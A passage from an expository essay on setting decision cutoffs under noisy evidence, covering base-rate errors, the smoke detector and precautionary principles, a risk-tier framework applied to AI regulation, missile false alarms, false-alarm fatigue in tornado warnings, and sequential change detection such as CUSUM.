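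To remove the avoidable loss, probabilities need to be accurate only where the decision changes. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* considers scores that rise with the true frequency of a disease. Of all the ways to convert such a score into a probability, those that are accurate at the probability where treatment becomes worthwhile give the greatest benefit. In the two-state example, the decision-maker needs to know which reading corresponds to a posterior of 1/101, but not whether a much higher reading means 50 or 80 percent.

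The share of correct decisions is a poor guide to avoidable loss. At σ = 0.5, the adjusted cutoff is right in only 48 percent of cases and the fixed cutoff in 84 percent. Raising the cutoff to 1.05 gives the highest possible accuracy, 93 percent, but an average cost of 5.41. Lynn and Barrett found a milder conflict between accuracy and payoff in an experiment on recognizing angry faces. Among the 67 participants who lost more points for a miss than for a false alarm, those more willing to call a face angry tended to be less accurate but earn more points.

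### Errors in the cutoff and the base rate

A decision-maker who adjusts the cutoff may still set it at the wrong value. The table shows the average loss at σ = 0.5 when the cutoff is above or below its best value of −0.10.

| Size of the error | Cost if the cutoff is too low | Cost if the cutoff is too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 4.22 |

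A cutoff that is too low leads at worst to stopping every time, a loss of 0.90, while one that is too high can lead to never stopping, a loss of 10. A cutoff somewhat below the calculated one is therefore safer when the size of the likely error is known but its direction is not. A sensor that always reads 0.5 too low also raises the loss to 1.33.

An error of a given size in the cutoff matters less when the risk estimate is noisier. A cutoff that is 0.25 too high adds 0.43 to the average loss at σ = 0.25, 0.13 at σ = 0.5 and 0.003 at σ = 1. The fixed cutoff still does worse as noise grows because its distance from the adjusted cutoff increases with σ², from 0.15 at σ = 0.25 to 2.41 at σ = 1.

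Even a partial adjustment can be worthwhile. People usually adjust too little, and *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports the same pattern in all five conditions of its experiment. At σ = 0.5, moving the cutoff only halfway from 0.5 to −0.10 reduces the loss to 0.86, which removes about four fifths of the avoidable loss. At σ = 1, however, moving it halfway gives a loss of 1.13, so always stopping would be better.

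A wrong base rate leads to a wrong cutoff. The next table again uses σ = 0.5 and a true base rate of 10 percent, but the decision-maker calculates the cutoff from a different base rate.

| Assumed base rate | Resulting cutoff | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 1.72 |
| 2% | 0.32 | 1.11 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 10% | −0.10 | 0.66 |
| 20% | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| 50% | −0.65 | 0.82 |

Assuming half or double the true base rate makes little difference, but assuming a tenth of it makes the adjustment useless, because a cutoff of 0.5 is almost exactly right for someone who believes danger is present in 1 percent of cases. Underestimating the loss from a miss has a similar effect. A decision-maker who has the right base rate but puts the loss from a miss at 10 instead of 100 incurs a loss of 1.62.

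### When should the sprinklers go off?

A writer on an online forum studied errors of this kind with a model of a building's sprinkler system. A sensor measures particles in the air, and the sprinklers go off when the reading passes a threshold. A fire costs D if the sprinklers stay off. Setting them off costs T, whether or not there is a fire, and always prevents the damage. If P is the probability of a fire, the best threshold is the reading at which the likelihood ratio equals

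(1 − P)/[P(D/T − 1)]

This is the rule from the previous section, with a false alarm costing T and a miss costing a net D − T.

The first version of the model counted the building's value twice, as a gain when a fire was put out and as a loss when a fire was missed. The writer corrected this after a reader pointed it out, and the conclusions still held. The two-state example shows why such an error can be fairly harmless. With T = 1 and D = 101, counting the building twice raises the apparent cost of a miss from 100 to 201. At σ = 0.5, this moves the cutoff from −0.10 to −0.28 but raises the true average cost only from 0.66 to 0.69.

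The writer then calculated the loss from misjudging the odds of a fire by a factor of 20, for D/T values from 1 to 100,000 and a wide range of fire probabilities. Underestimating the odds could be much worse than overestimating them, especially when fires were rare but very destructive. The same is true in the two-state example at σ = 0.5, where underestimating the odds of danger by a factor of 20 raises the average cost to 2.49, while overestimating them by the same factor raises it only to 0.86.

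The asymmetry reverses when the loss from a miss is small enough that never stopping is the better default. If that loss is only 3, the best cutoff has an average loss of 0.15. Underestimating the odds of danger by a factor of 20 raises the average to 0.26, and overestimating them by the same factor raises it to 0.44. Always leaning towards caution is justified only if there is some reason to think that misses are the greater risk overall, given how often danger occurs.

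### Readings of mixed precision

Many organizations receive readings of different quality, perhaps because they have both old and new sensors. Suppose half the cases have σ = 0.25 and half σ = 0.5, with a miss again counted as a loss of 100. Using the best cutoff for each group loses 0.12 in the precise half and 0.66 in the noisy half, or 0.39 on average. The best common cutoff is about 0.15, which is too low for the precise readings and too high for the noisy ones. It loses 0.25 in the precise half and 0.79 in the noisy half, or 0.52 on average.

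The difference of 0.13 is avoidable only if the decision-maker knows which sensor produced each reading. A common cutoff on the raw readings ignores that information. If nobody knows the sensor, no rule can do better than 0.52, and the remedy is to start recording it. As with the well tests, an organization that has the record can keep a single cutoff by applying it to the posterior instead of the raw reading.

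Comparing the average quality of approved cases may not reveal the loss from noise. Suppose two laboratories measure the quality of product batches, and both approve any batch that measures above a standard that 90 percent of batches truly meet. The first laboratory measures without error. The second has normally distributed errors as large as the natural variation between batches. The first approves 90 percent of batches, and their average true quality is 0.20 standard deviations above the mean for all batches. The second approves only 82 percent, but their average true quality is higher, at 0.23 standard deviations above the mean.

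The second laboratory looks better when judged by the average quality of the batches it approves, even though it approves some bad batches and rejects many good ones. Its errors mostly affect batches near the standard, and rejecting batches that barely meet the standard raises the average of the rest. Lu and Smits show that, when quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, noise can raise this average only if more than about 80 percent of cases would pass an error-free test. Safety screening often meets that condition, because most of the cases it examines are safe.

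## False alarms and misses when an error cannot be undone

The examples so far assigned a known, finite loss to a miss and assumed that the decision-maker would survive it. But some misses kill the decision-maker or destroy something irreplaceable. If the loss is finite, the same formulas apply, but the resulting cutoffs can look far too cautious and depend on numbers that nobody can check.

### The smoke detector principle

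The body's defences, such as pain, vomiting, coughing and panic, often go off when nothing is wrong. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that natural selection would produce this pattern, because an unnecessary response usually costs little and a missing one can be fatal. If a response costs C_R, an unanswered danger costs C_D and the response gives complete protection, an animal should respond whenever the probability of danger exceeds

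C_R/C_D

In Nesse's example, an animal hears a noise that a lion might have made. Fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so the animal should flee if the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. At exactly 1 percent, fleeing from 100 such noises uses 10,000 calories and avoids one attack on average, so the animal breaks even. This is the earlier rule q > K/(K + L) with K = 100 and L = 9,900. L is 9,900 rather than 10,000 because fleeing from a real lion also uses 100 calories.

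Nesse's conclusion that 99 percent of these responses will be false alarms holds only for noises right at the cutoff, because the animal also flees from louder noises, which are more likely to be lions. If lions make 1 percent of all noises, the best cutoff in the two-state model is 0.5, and about 95 percent of alarms are false at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25, 70 percent of alarms are false, and the animal detects 98 percent of lions, up from 84 percent. As Nesse also points out, better information reduces both false alarms and misses.

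The principle holds only when danger is rare as well as costly. If lions made half of all noises, the animal should flee from nearly every noise, but only 47 percent of its alarms would be false. The response also has to work, because if fleeing saves the animal only half the time, the probability cutoff doubles to 2 percent.

Nesse uses the principle to explain why doctors can usually suppress a cough or a fever without harm. Most coughs and fevers are unnecessary or stronger than they need to be. But many harmless suppressions do not show that the defence is badly set, because its value comes from the few cases where it is needed. Suppressing a cough too much after surgery, for example, can lead to pneumonia.

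### The precautionary principle as a corner solution

As the loss from a miss grows, the best cutoff falls, until the decision-maker acts on almost any reading. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) use this limit to interpret the precautionary principle, which entered environmental policy in West Germany in the 1970s. Under the best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

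On this reading, the precautionary principle corrects a mismatch between science and policy. Scientists often accept a finding only if it passes a test with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, regardless of the losses from each kind of error. In the two-state model with σ = 1, such a test detects only 26 percent of dangers. If the base rate is 10 percent and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a regulator who waits for a significant result has an average loss of 7.45 per decision, compared with 0.90 for one who always intervenes. A regulator who follows the principle avoids most of that loss without calculating anything, which is why Kaivanto and Kwon call it a "patch".

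Always intervening corresponds to the top right corner of the ROC plot. It is optimal when every possible reading has a likelihood ratio of at least k, the value (1 − p)K/(pL) at which acting becomes worthwhile. Economists call an optimum at the edge of the possible range a corner solution. Kaivanto and Kwon state that with very noisy evidence (σ = 5 in the units of the two-state model), always intervening is optimal once k is below 0.5.

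When readings are normally distributed, the likelihood ratio falls towards zero as the reading falls, so some readings are always low enough to justify going ahead. At k = 0.5, the best rule intervenes in 99.96 percent of safe cases, which on a graph is hard to tell from always intervening. For some other kinds of noise, the best policy can be to ignore the reading and always intervene. With the Cauchy noise described earlier, the likelihood ratio never falls below about 0.17, so at a base rate of 10 percent and a false-alarm loss of 1, always intervening is best if the loss from a miss exceeds about 52.

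### Red, amber and green

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) revises the argument and applies it to AI. Industry groups in the European Union have promoted the innovation principle since 2013. Under this principle, regulators should count the losses from blocking useful technology. Its moderate form is compatible with a moderate precautionary principle, because each emphasizes one of the two errors. A regulator who counts both errors should stop an innovation (red) when k is very low and allow it (green) when k is very high, with an amber region in between.

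Kaivanto's paper recognizes that an exact corner would need k to be zero or infinite if the readings are normal. It therefore introduces a tolerance, ε, for the probability that a reading contradicts the regulator's default. A sufficient condition for red is that at most a share ε of safe readings fall below the best cutoff. For green, it is enough that at most a share ε of dangerous readings lie above it. In the two-state model, this puts the boundary between amber and red at

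ln k = Φ⁻¹(ε)/σ − 1/(2σ²)

and the boundary between amber and green at the same distance above zero. The table applies this to a base rate of 10 percent, a false-alarm loss of 1 and a tolerance of 1 percent.

| σ | Green if a miss costs less than | Red if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 7,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 150 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 33 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 15 |

A loss of 100 from a miss is in the amber region at σ = 1 and in the red region at σ = 2. As σ grows, the amber region shrinks towards 9, the break-even loss for someone who has no reading. Kaivanto suggests that this could explain some political polarization. People who don't trust the science treat it as pure noise, so they demand a ban if they think the loss from a miss is slightly above the break-even loss, and want no restrictions if they think it is slightly below.

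Kaivanto's model contains one decision and no option to wait. Although Kaivanto calls the amber policy "wait-and-monitor", amber strictly means that the regulator should base the decision on the reading. The paper accounts for some of the value of later evidence by adding it to the loss from wrongly permitting something harmful and irreversible.

Regulatory sandboxes are Kaivanto's main practical example. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a firm test a product on a limited scale for a limited time, as the UK medicines regulator has done since 2024 with AI used as a medical device. Limiting the scale is supposed to keep the decision in the amber region. But a trial with a tenth of the users may have a tenth of the benefits as well as a tenth of the harm, which leaves k unchanged. The argument works if the trial reduces the possible harm by more than it reduces the benefits, for instance because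 the regulator can still reverse the damage at that scale. The regulator also learns from the trial, which is an additional benefit.

Kaivanto thinks that sandboxes are a poor fit for foundation models, general-purpose AI systems that developers and users can adapt to many tasks. Nobody can list all their uses, including careless and malicious ones, or therefore identify the losses that the decision model requires. This is a serious limit, although a regulator may not need an exact figure. At σ = 2, someone who puts the loss from a miss at 100 and someone who puts it at 10,000 should both choose red. They would have to agree only on the base rate, the noise and a loss above 33.

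### When nobody can put a bound on the loss

Uncertainty about the size of a finite loss isn't a problem in itself. If the loss from a miss is equally likely to be 30 or 3,000, whatever the reading, someone minimizing expected loss should use the average, 1,515. At σ = 1, that average is well inside the red region, even though 30 would be amber.

However, the average may have no natural limit. Suppose that a miss causes a loss of 10 with a probability of 90 percent, 100 with a probability of 9 percent, 1,000 with a probability of 0.9 percent, and so on. Each further power of ten adds 9 to the average. An analyst who stops at losses of a million gets an average of 54 and an amber light at σ = 1. An analyst who continues to 10²⁰ gets 180 and a red light. They differ only about losses with a probability of less than one in a million, which no one is likely to observe.

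Treating the loss as infinite determines the decision only if the other error has a finite loss. A regulator who regards any extinction as infinitely bad should ban anything that might cause one. But if the banned technology might also have prevented an extinction, both errors have infinite expected losses and k is undefined. Psychologists call things that people refuse to trade for anything else "protected values", and Kaivanto argues that the strictest versions of both principles rest on them. One such version would prohibit an activity until science shows that it will cause no damage, which amounts to a permanent ban because no noisy reading can show that.

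An intervention can create dangers of its own, and any version of the principle that covers only the danger being prevented leaves them out. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes that did much less damage to ozone. Some of the substitutes were toxic in animal tests, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. Kaivanto counts losses like these against intervening, whether or not the original danger is real. With σ = 2, a false-alarm loss of 1 and a miss loss of 100, the decision is in the red region. If the intervention causes a loss of 5, the false-alarm loss rises to 6 and the net miss loss falls to 95. This raises k from 0.09 to 0.57 and moves the decision to amber.

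A regulator therefore cannot decide whether precaution is justified before choosing a particular measure. Kaivanto proposes calculating k separately for each candidate measure, then comparing the total costs and benefits of those that qualify. In practice, people apply the principle selectively. Kaivanto and Kwon note that campaigners have invoked it against neonicotinoid pesticides as a cause of honeybee losses, but not against parasites or habitat loss. They attribute this partly to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from doing nothing.

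### Risk over many decisions

A risk that seems acceptable in one decision can become very large if the same rule operates many times. If each of n independent decisions carries a probability r of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 1 percent and n = 100, this is 63 percent. Keeping the total risk below 1 percent over 100 decisions requires a risk below about 1 in 10,000 per decision. The next table shows the implications for a cutoff if 10 percent of cases are dangerous and every miss causes a disaster.

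| σ | Cutoff | Chance of at least one miss in 100 decisions | Safe cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 80% | 16% |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 13% | 58% |
| 0.5 | −0.54 | 1% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 1% | 18% |

A cutoff of −0.10 is best when the loss from a miss is set at 100, but it still leaves about a one in eight chance of a disaster over 100 decisions. Reducing that chance to 1 percent requires stopping 86 percent of safe cases with the same sensor, or only 18 percent with half the noise.

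These figures do not prove that a decision-maker should lower the cutoff as the number of decisions grows. If losses add up, 100 decisions have 100 times the expected loss from both misses and false alarms, so the best cutoff stays the same. A lower cutoff is justified if the original estimate of the loss left something out, or if society has set a limit on the total risk.

One thing that an estimate can leave out is the future. Suppose that each safe decision to go ahead yields a benefit of 1, stopping yields nothing and a miss ends everything. If the remaining opportunities are worth V in total, stopping preserves V, while going ahead is worth (1 − q)(1 + V) on average. Going ahead is better only if

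q < 1/(1 + V)

The clearest reason for extra caution about an error that cannot be undone is that the loss includes everything the decision-maker could have done afterwards. The highest acceptable probability of danger is 10 percent when that lost future is worth 9 safe decisions, and 0.1 percent when it is worth 999.

The 63 percent figure also assumes independent risks. If all 100 decisions depend on the same assumption, and there is a 1 percent chance that it is wrong and would cause a disaster every time, the chance of at least one disaster is still only 1 percent. (Testing one system repeatedly until it passes raises different problems.)

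### When more danger calls for a higher cutoff

The value of the future can vary, and it may fall as danger becomes more common. Trimmer and colleagues base their objection to standard signal detection theory on this. In their model, an animal must forage or flee. It loses one unit of energy in each period and gains two by foraging. It dies if it runs out of energy or forages when a predator is present, and it can breed once it has 10 units.

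For an animal with five units and a 10 percent risk of a predator in each period, Trimmer and colleagues calculated the chance of reaching 10 units after each outcome. It is 90.4 percent after foraging safely, 85.6 percent after fleeing and zero after meeting a predator. A miss is therefore about 17.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The standard theory keeps these values fixed, so when the risk of a predator rises from 5 to 20 percent, the best cutoff falls from 0.52 to 0.13 in the units of the two-state model. But the values change with the risk, because a higher risk in every future period makes the animal's survival worth less, and fleeing only postpones that risk. When the model accounts for this, the best cutoff rises instead, as noted earlier.

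The reversal depends on two assumptions. First, fleeing has to use up reserves that the animal needs later; otherwise the standard result would hold. Second, the danger has to persist, because an animal that expects the predators to leave soon should flee readily and eat when they have gone. Adding a fixed risk of death from other causes, such as disease, produces a mixture of the two results. The best cutoff falls as predators go from very rare to fairly common, then rises as they become more common still.

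There is some evidence that animals behave this way. Trimmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which cichlid fish that had lived with high background risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues than fish from safer conditions, though they describe the evidence across species as mixed.

The same reasoning can apply to institutions. A hospital that cancels operations whenever an epidemic seems likely may face the same threat next month with a longer waiting list and sicker patients. But when a town evacuates before a hurricane, the danger passes and the residents can go home. The standard advice to be more cautious when danger is more common is reasonable for the town but could be wrong for the hospital.

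### When the false alarm is the catastrophe

In November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a large-scale Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The system had probably registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches.

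In a missile-warning system, a miss would be a catastrophe, but so would a false alarm that led to retaliation against a country that had not attacked. If the two are equally bad, the decision-maker should launch only if the probability of an attack is above 50 percent. The cutoff should arguably be much higher, since retaliation would not save the people the first missiles were about to kill.

The low base rate raises the cutoff on the reading further. Suppose, for illustration, that one alert in a million is real and the two errors are equally bad. A launch would then require a likelihood ratio of about a million. In the two-state model with σ = 0.5, the cutoff is 3.95, almost six standard deviations above the average reading in a real attack. In practice the rule amounts to never launching on this reading alone, which is the opposite extreme from the precautionary principle. The cutoff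 depends on the base rate and on how the two losses compare, so the severity of a miss cannot justify a low cutoff by itself.

Both incidents also show why a strong reading may be weak evidence. A computer running a simulated attack can display thousands of missiles as easily as five, so the size of the attack on the screens in 1979 did little to rule out a fault. Petrov, by contrast, treated a small number of missiles as a sign of error. Neither judgement fits a rule that more missiles on the screen always mean a greater probability of attack.

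A single alert can trigger several actions, and each needs its own cutoff. Calling another radar station takes almost no effort, so an officer should do it on very slight evidence. Putting bomber crews on alert takes more effort and might alarm the other side, so it needs stronger evidence. Launching missiles requires near certainty. The main argument for launching quickly is that an incoming strike could destroy the missiles on the ground. Missiles on submarines are much harder to destroy, so a country that has them loses less by waiting for confirmation.

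### The cry-wolf effect

False alarms can also do damage gradually, by teaching people to ignore warnings. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) gives the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a gas blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. The rig's general alarm had been switched off so that false alarms would not wake people at night, and this may have added to the death toll.

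Lowering the cutoff can leave more people unprotected if they respond less as false alarms increase. With σ = 0.5 and a base rate of 10 percent, a cutoff of 0.5 catches 84 percent of dangers, and 63 percent of its alarms are false. A cutoff of −0.10 catches 99 percent of dangers, but 84 percent of its alarms are false. If people respond to every alarm at the higher cutoff, the lower cutoff protects more of them only when they respond to more than about 85 percent of its alarms, so a fairly small loss of trust would cancel the benefit.

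The best-known evidence on whether frequent false alarms lead to more casualties comes from tornado warnings in the United States. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed), controlling for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. They also found that false alarms and the amount of advance warning had effects of about the same size. The National Weather Service therefore could not expect to reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

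Lim, Liu and Egnoto reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on four surveys of a total of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, but the residents thought warnings were more accurate than that. Their estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio in their county, and the actual ratio did not predict whether they said they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to say they protected themselves.

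Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which matter more than survey answers, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that their controls missed. Lim and colleagues could ask individuals about their beliefs, but people may not act in a storm as they say they do. Their findings do complicate the cry-wolf explanation, because it is unclear how a local false-alarm ratio could change the behaviour of residents who don't know it. Repeated false alarms might still affect people who never estimate the ratio, or might lead local officials and broadcasters to treat warnings less seriously. An agency choosing a cutoff should allow for some loss of trust, but these studies don't establish how much.

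### What people will pay for a warning

Ugarov and colleagues measured how people value the two errors when they know the error rates in advance. They gave each of 207 participants at the University of Arkansas $25. A participant who drew a black ball lost $20 of it unless they had paid $5 for protection. Before deciding whether to pay, participants could receive a hint about the ball's colour from a cartoon gremlin picked at random from a group. Some gremlins always told the truth, some always said "black" and some always said "white". Participants could see the make-up of the group, which determined the false-alarm and miss rates, but not which gremlin had spoken.

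As with any test, the value of a hint is the expected cost that it saves. If π is the chance of a black ball, and F and M are the false-alarm and miss rates, this is

min(5, 20π) − 5[π(1 − M) + (1 − π)F] − 20πM

or zero if the result is negative. The table gives the value of three kinds of hint.

| Chance of a black ball | No errors | False-alarm rate of one third, no misses | Miss rate of one third, no false alarms |
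|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $0 | $1.00 |
| 20% | $3.00 | $1.67 | $2.00 |
| 30% | $3.50 | $2.33 | $2.00 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $1.67 | $0 |

False alarms reduce the value of the hint more than misses do when black balls are rare, because there are many more chances for false alarms to occur, while misses reduce it more when black balls are common. A miss costs a net $15 and a false alarm only $5. But when 10 percent of the balls are black, a source that gives false alarms a third of the time is worthless, while one that misses a third of black balls is still worth $1.

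Participants' offers were close to these values on average, but only 22 percent were within 50 cents of them. Offers fell by about the same amount for false alarms and for misses, whatever the chance of a black ball. When that chance was 10 or 20 percent, participants overpaid by an average of 61 cents for hints that could be false alarms but never misses.

Ugarov and colleagues tested several explanations, including attitudes to risk and mistakes in using Bayes' rule, and none fully accounted for the pattern. They think many people don't distinguish between the two errors. When asked how they had decided whether to buy protection, 70 participants mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins, and some of them bought it whenever the group contained at least one dishonest gremlin.

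Participants' choices after each hint support this explanation. If a group contains only honest gremlins and gremlins that always say "black", a hint of "white" must be true. Even so, the possibility of false alarms made some participants doubt that hint, and 28 percent paid for protection after it, compared with 5 percent when every gremlin was honest.

The possibility of false alarms had almost no effect on how participants responded to the alarm itself. After a hint of "black", 81 percent bought protection if the group of gremlins could give false alarms but not misses, compared with 83 percent if every gremlin was honest. This is only weak evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because participants read the error rates on a screen instead of experiencing repeated false alarms, and they could lose only $20. It does suggest that an agency should be careful about using public demand to set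 a cutoff, because people may pay for a warning system for rare dangers even when it gives so many false alarms that they would be better off without it.

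## Acting on one reading or on accumulated evidence

In most of the examples so far, each decision depended on a single reading. A gauge that reports every hour produces a long series of readings, and a cutoff on the latest one doesn't use the rest.

Suppose a gauge with σ = 1 reads 0.9 ten times, and the base rate of danger is 10 percent. In the two-state model, a single reading of 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability of danger only to 14 percent. If the errors in the ten readings are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 55, which raises the probability to 86 percent. A cutoff of 3 on the latest reading would never trigger an alarm, however many times the gauge read 0.9. A cutoff of 0.5 would trigger one at the first reading, but 31 percent of safe readings also exceed 0.5, so ten safe readings would almost always include a false alarm.

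### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test for a series of readings taken while the true state stays the same. Before the test starts, the decision-maker chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and miss rate, β.

1. Take a reading x and add (x − 1/2)/σ² to a running total, which starts at zero. This total is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for all the readings so far.
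2. If the total is at or above ln[(1 − β)/α], stop and treat the case as dangerous.
3. If the total is at or below ln[β/(1 − α)], stop and treat the case as safe.
4. Otherwise, take another reading.

The upper limit keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1/A, where A is (1 − β)/α. Any series of readings that ends at the upper limit is at least A times as probable under danger as under safety. Adding the probabilities of all such series shows that the hit rate is at least A times the false-alarm rate, and the hit rate cannot exceed 1. The same argument in reverse gives the lower limit.

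With both error rates set at 1 percent, the limits are 4.6 and −4.6. At σ = 1 the test takes about 10 readings on average, while a test with the number of readings fixed in advance takes 22 for the same accuracy. The average is lower because clear cases end early, though a few doubtful ones take more than 22. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low takes fewer readings on average in either state.

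The two limits are also cutoffs on the posterior probability. With a base rate of 10 percent, the test stops when the posterior reaches about 92 percent or falls to about 0.1 percent.

### Detecting a change

Wald's test does not suit a pump that has run safely for months but may fail tomorrow. At σ = 1, a hundred safe readings would bring the running total to about −50, and it would take about a hundred dangerous readings to cancel them.

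The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. If W is the total before the reading x, the new total is

max[0, W + (x − 1/2)/σ²]

Safe readings lower the total towards zero, and dangerous ones raise it by an average of 0.5 each. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a cutoff. At σ = 1, the readings −0.3, 0.9, 0.1, 1.4 and 1.2 give totals of 0, 0.4, 0, 0.9 and 1.6.

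A cumulative sum can detect a change too small to see in a plot of the readings. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, simulated such a change by raising the mean of a series by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings. The cumulative sum passed a cutoff of 2 after 60 more readings. A cutoff of 1 would have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

Albert Shiryaev's rule instead raises an alarm when the posterior probability that the change has already happened passes a cutoff. It needs an estimate of λ, the chance that the change occurs just before any given reading. If the posterior was q after the last reading, it rises to q + (1 − q)λ before the next one, and Bayes' rule then updates it using the new reading. With λ = 1 percent and σ = 1, a first reading of 1.5 gives a posterior of 2.7 percent, and a second reading of 2 raises it to 14.5 percent.

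Each rule is optimal for a different purpose. Shiryaev's has the shortest average delay among rules with the same or lower probability of a false alarm, provided that λ is the same before every reading. The cumulative sum needs no λ. In 1971, Gary Lorden asked which rule has the shortest average delay in the worst case, given a minimum average time between false alarms. The worst case combines the least favourable time for the change with the least favourable readings before it. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, he showed that the cumulative sum comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes that George Moustakides later proved it is exactly optimal.

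Lorden's worst case can be too pessimistic. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which is the limit of Shiryaev's rule as λ approaches zero, also needs no base rate. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) reports that the Shiryaev–Roberts rule has the shortest average delay when the change comes after a very long period of monitoring. Accumulating evidence usually matters much more than which of these rules is used to do it.

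### Accumulated evidence against single readings

Factories use both approaches in quality inspection and have compared them for decades. A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations above or below normal. A cumulative-sum chart keeps two running totals, one for rises and one for falls. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the usual formula, which measures each deviation in units of σ and subtracts a constant k before adding it to the total. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is half the shift the inspector wants to detect, which matches the 1/2 in the two-state formula.

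The next table, from the statistical software maker JMP, gives the average number of readings before an alarm when k = 0.5 and the cutoff for the cumulative sum is 5.

| Shift in the mean (multiples of σ) | Single-reading chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

On the single-reading chart, a safe reading has a 0.135 percent chance of passing each of the two limits, so a false alarm occurs about once in 370 readings, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains. After a shift of one standard deviation, the nearer limit is two standard deviations away. Each reading then has a 2.3 percent chance of passing it, so an alarm takes 44 readings on average.

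At these settings the cumulative sum has fewer false alarms as well as a shorter delay, so the 44 and the 10 don't compare the two methods at equal false-alarm frequency, although people often quote them as if they did. Lowering the cumulative sum's cutoff to about 4.8 would give it one false alarm per 370 readings and cut its delay to about 9.9. Widening the single-reading chart's limits to 3.07 standard deviations would instead give that chart one false alarm per 465 readings and lengthen its delay to about 52. At equal false-alarm frequencies, the cumulative sum is between four and five times as fast.

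For shifts of about 2.5 standard deviations or more, the single-reading chart is at least as quick, because one such reading is usually enough. It is also the best rule when a late alarm is useless. Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given frequency of false alarms, it maximizes the chance of detecting a change on the first reading after it happens. A cutoff on the latest reading is therefore reasonable when dangers are large and sudden.

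### How delay grows with noise

The average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Twice as much noise therefore requires four times as many readings for the same precision. Change detection follows roughly the same law. When false alarms are rare, the average delay of the cumulative sum is approximately

ln(N)/D

where N is the average number of readings between false alarms and D is the average amount that a reading taken under danger adds to the total. In the two-state model D is 1/(2σ²), so the delay is about 2σ² ln(N).

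The next table uses N = 1,000 and a cutoff that detects only rises. The cumulative-sum delays come from a more accurate approximation by the statistician David Siegmund.

| σ | Average delay, single-reading cutoff | Average delay, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 55 | 10 |
| 2 | 210 | 31 |

Doubling the noise here makes the cumulative sum take about three times as long to reach the cutoff, rather than four. This is because a noisier reading adds less to the total, so the decision-maker can lower the cutoff without causing more false alarms. The factor approaches four as N grows, and is about 3.5 at one false alarm per million readings.

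If the harm grows while the decision-maker waits, noise does more harm than the delays alone suggest. Suppose the harm from a leak doubles every 10 readings after the leak starts. By the average time of detection, it has about doubled at σ = 1 and grown more than eightfold at σ = 2. The average harm is higher still, because late detections add disproportionately to it. If the leak becomes impossible to stop after 20 readings, a gauge with σ = 1 usually gives the alarm in time, while one with σ = 2 usually gives it too late.

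A growing danger may also become easier to see. Suppose the average reading rises by r each time after the change, instead of jumping by 1. After n readings the accumulated evidence is about r²n³/(6σ²), so the time needed to reach a given total grows only as σ to the power 2/3. Doubling the noise then makes detection take about 1.6 times as long. This assumes that the decision-maker knows how fast the reading will rise, and that the reading rises along with the harm. The second assumption fails if, for example, corrosion inside a pipe gets much worse before the pressure changes.

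### A cutoff on the posterior

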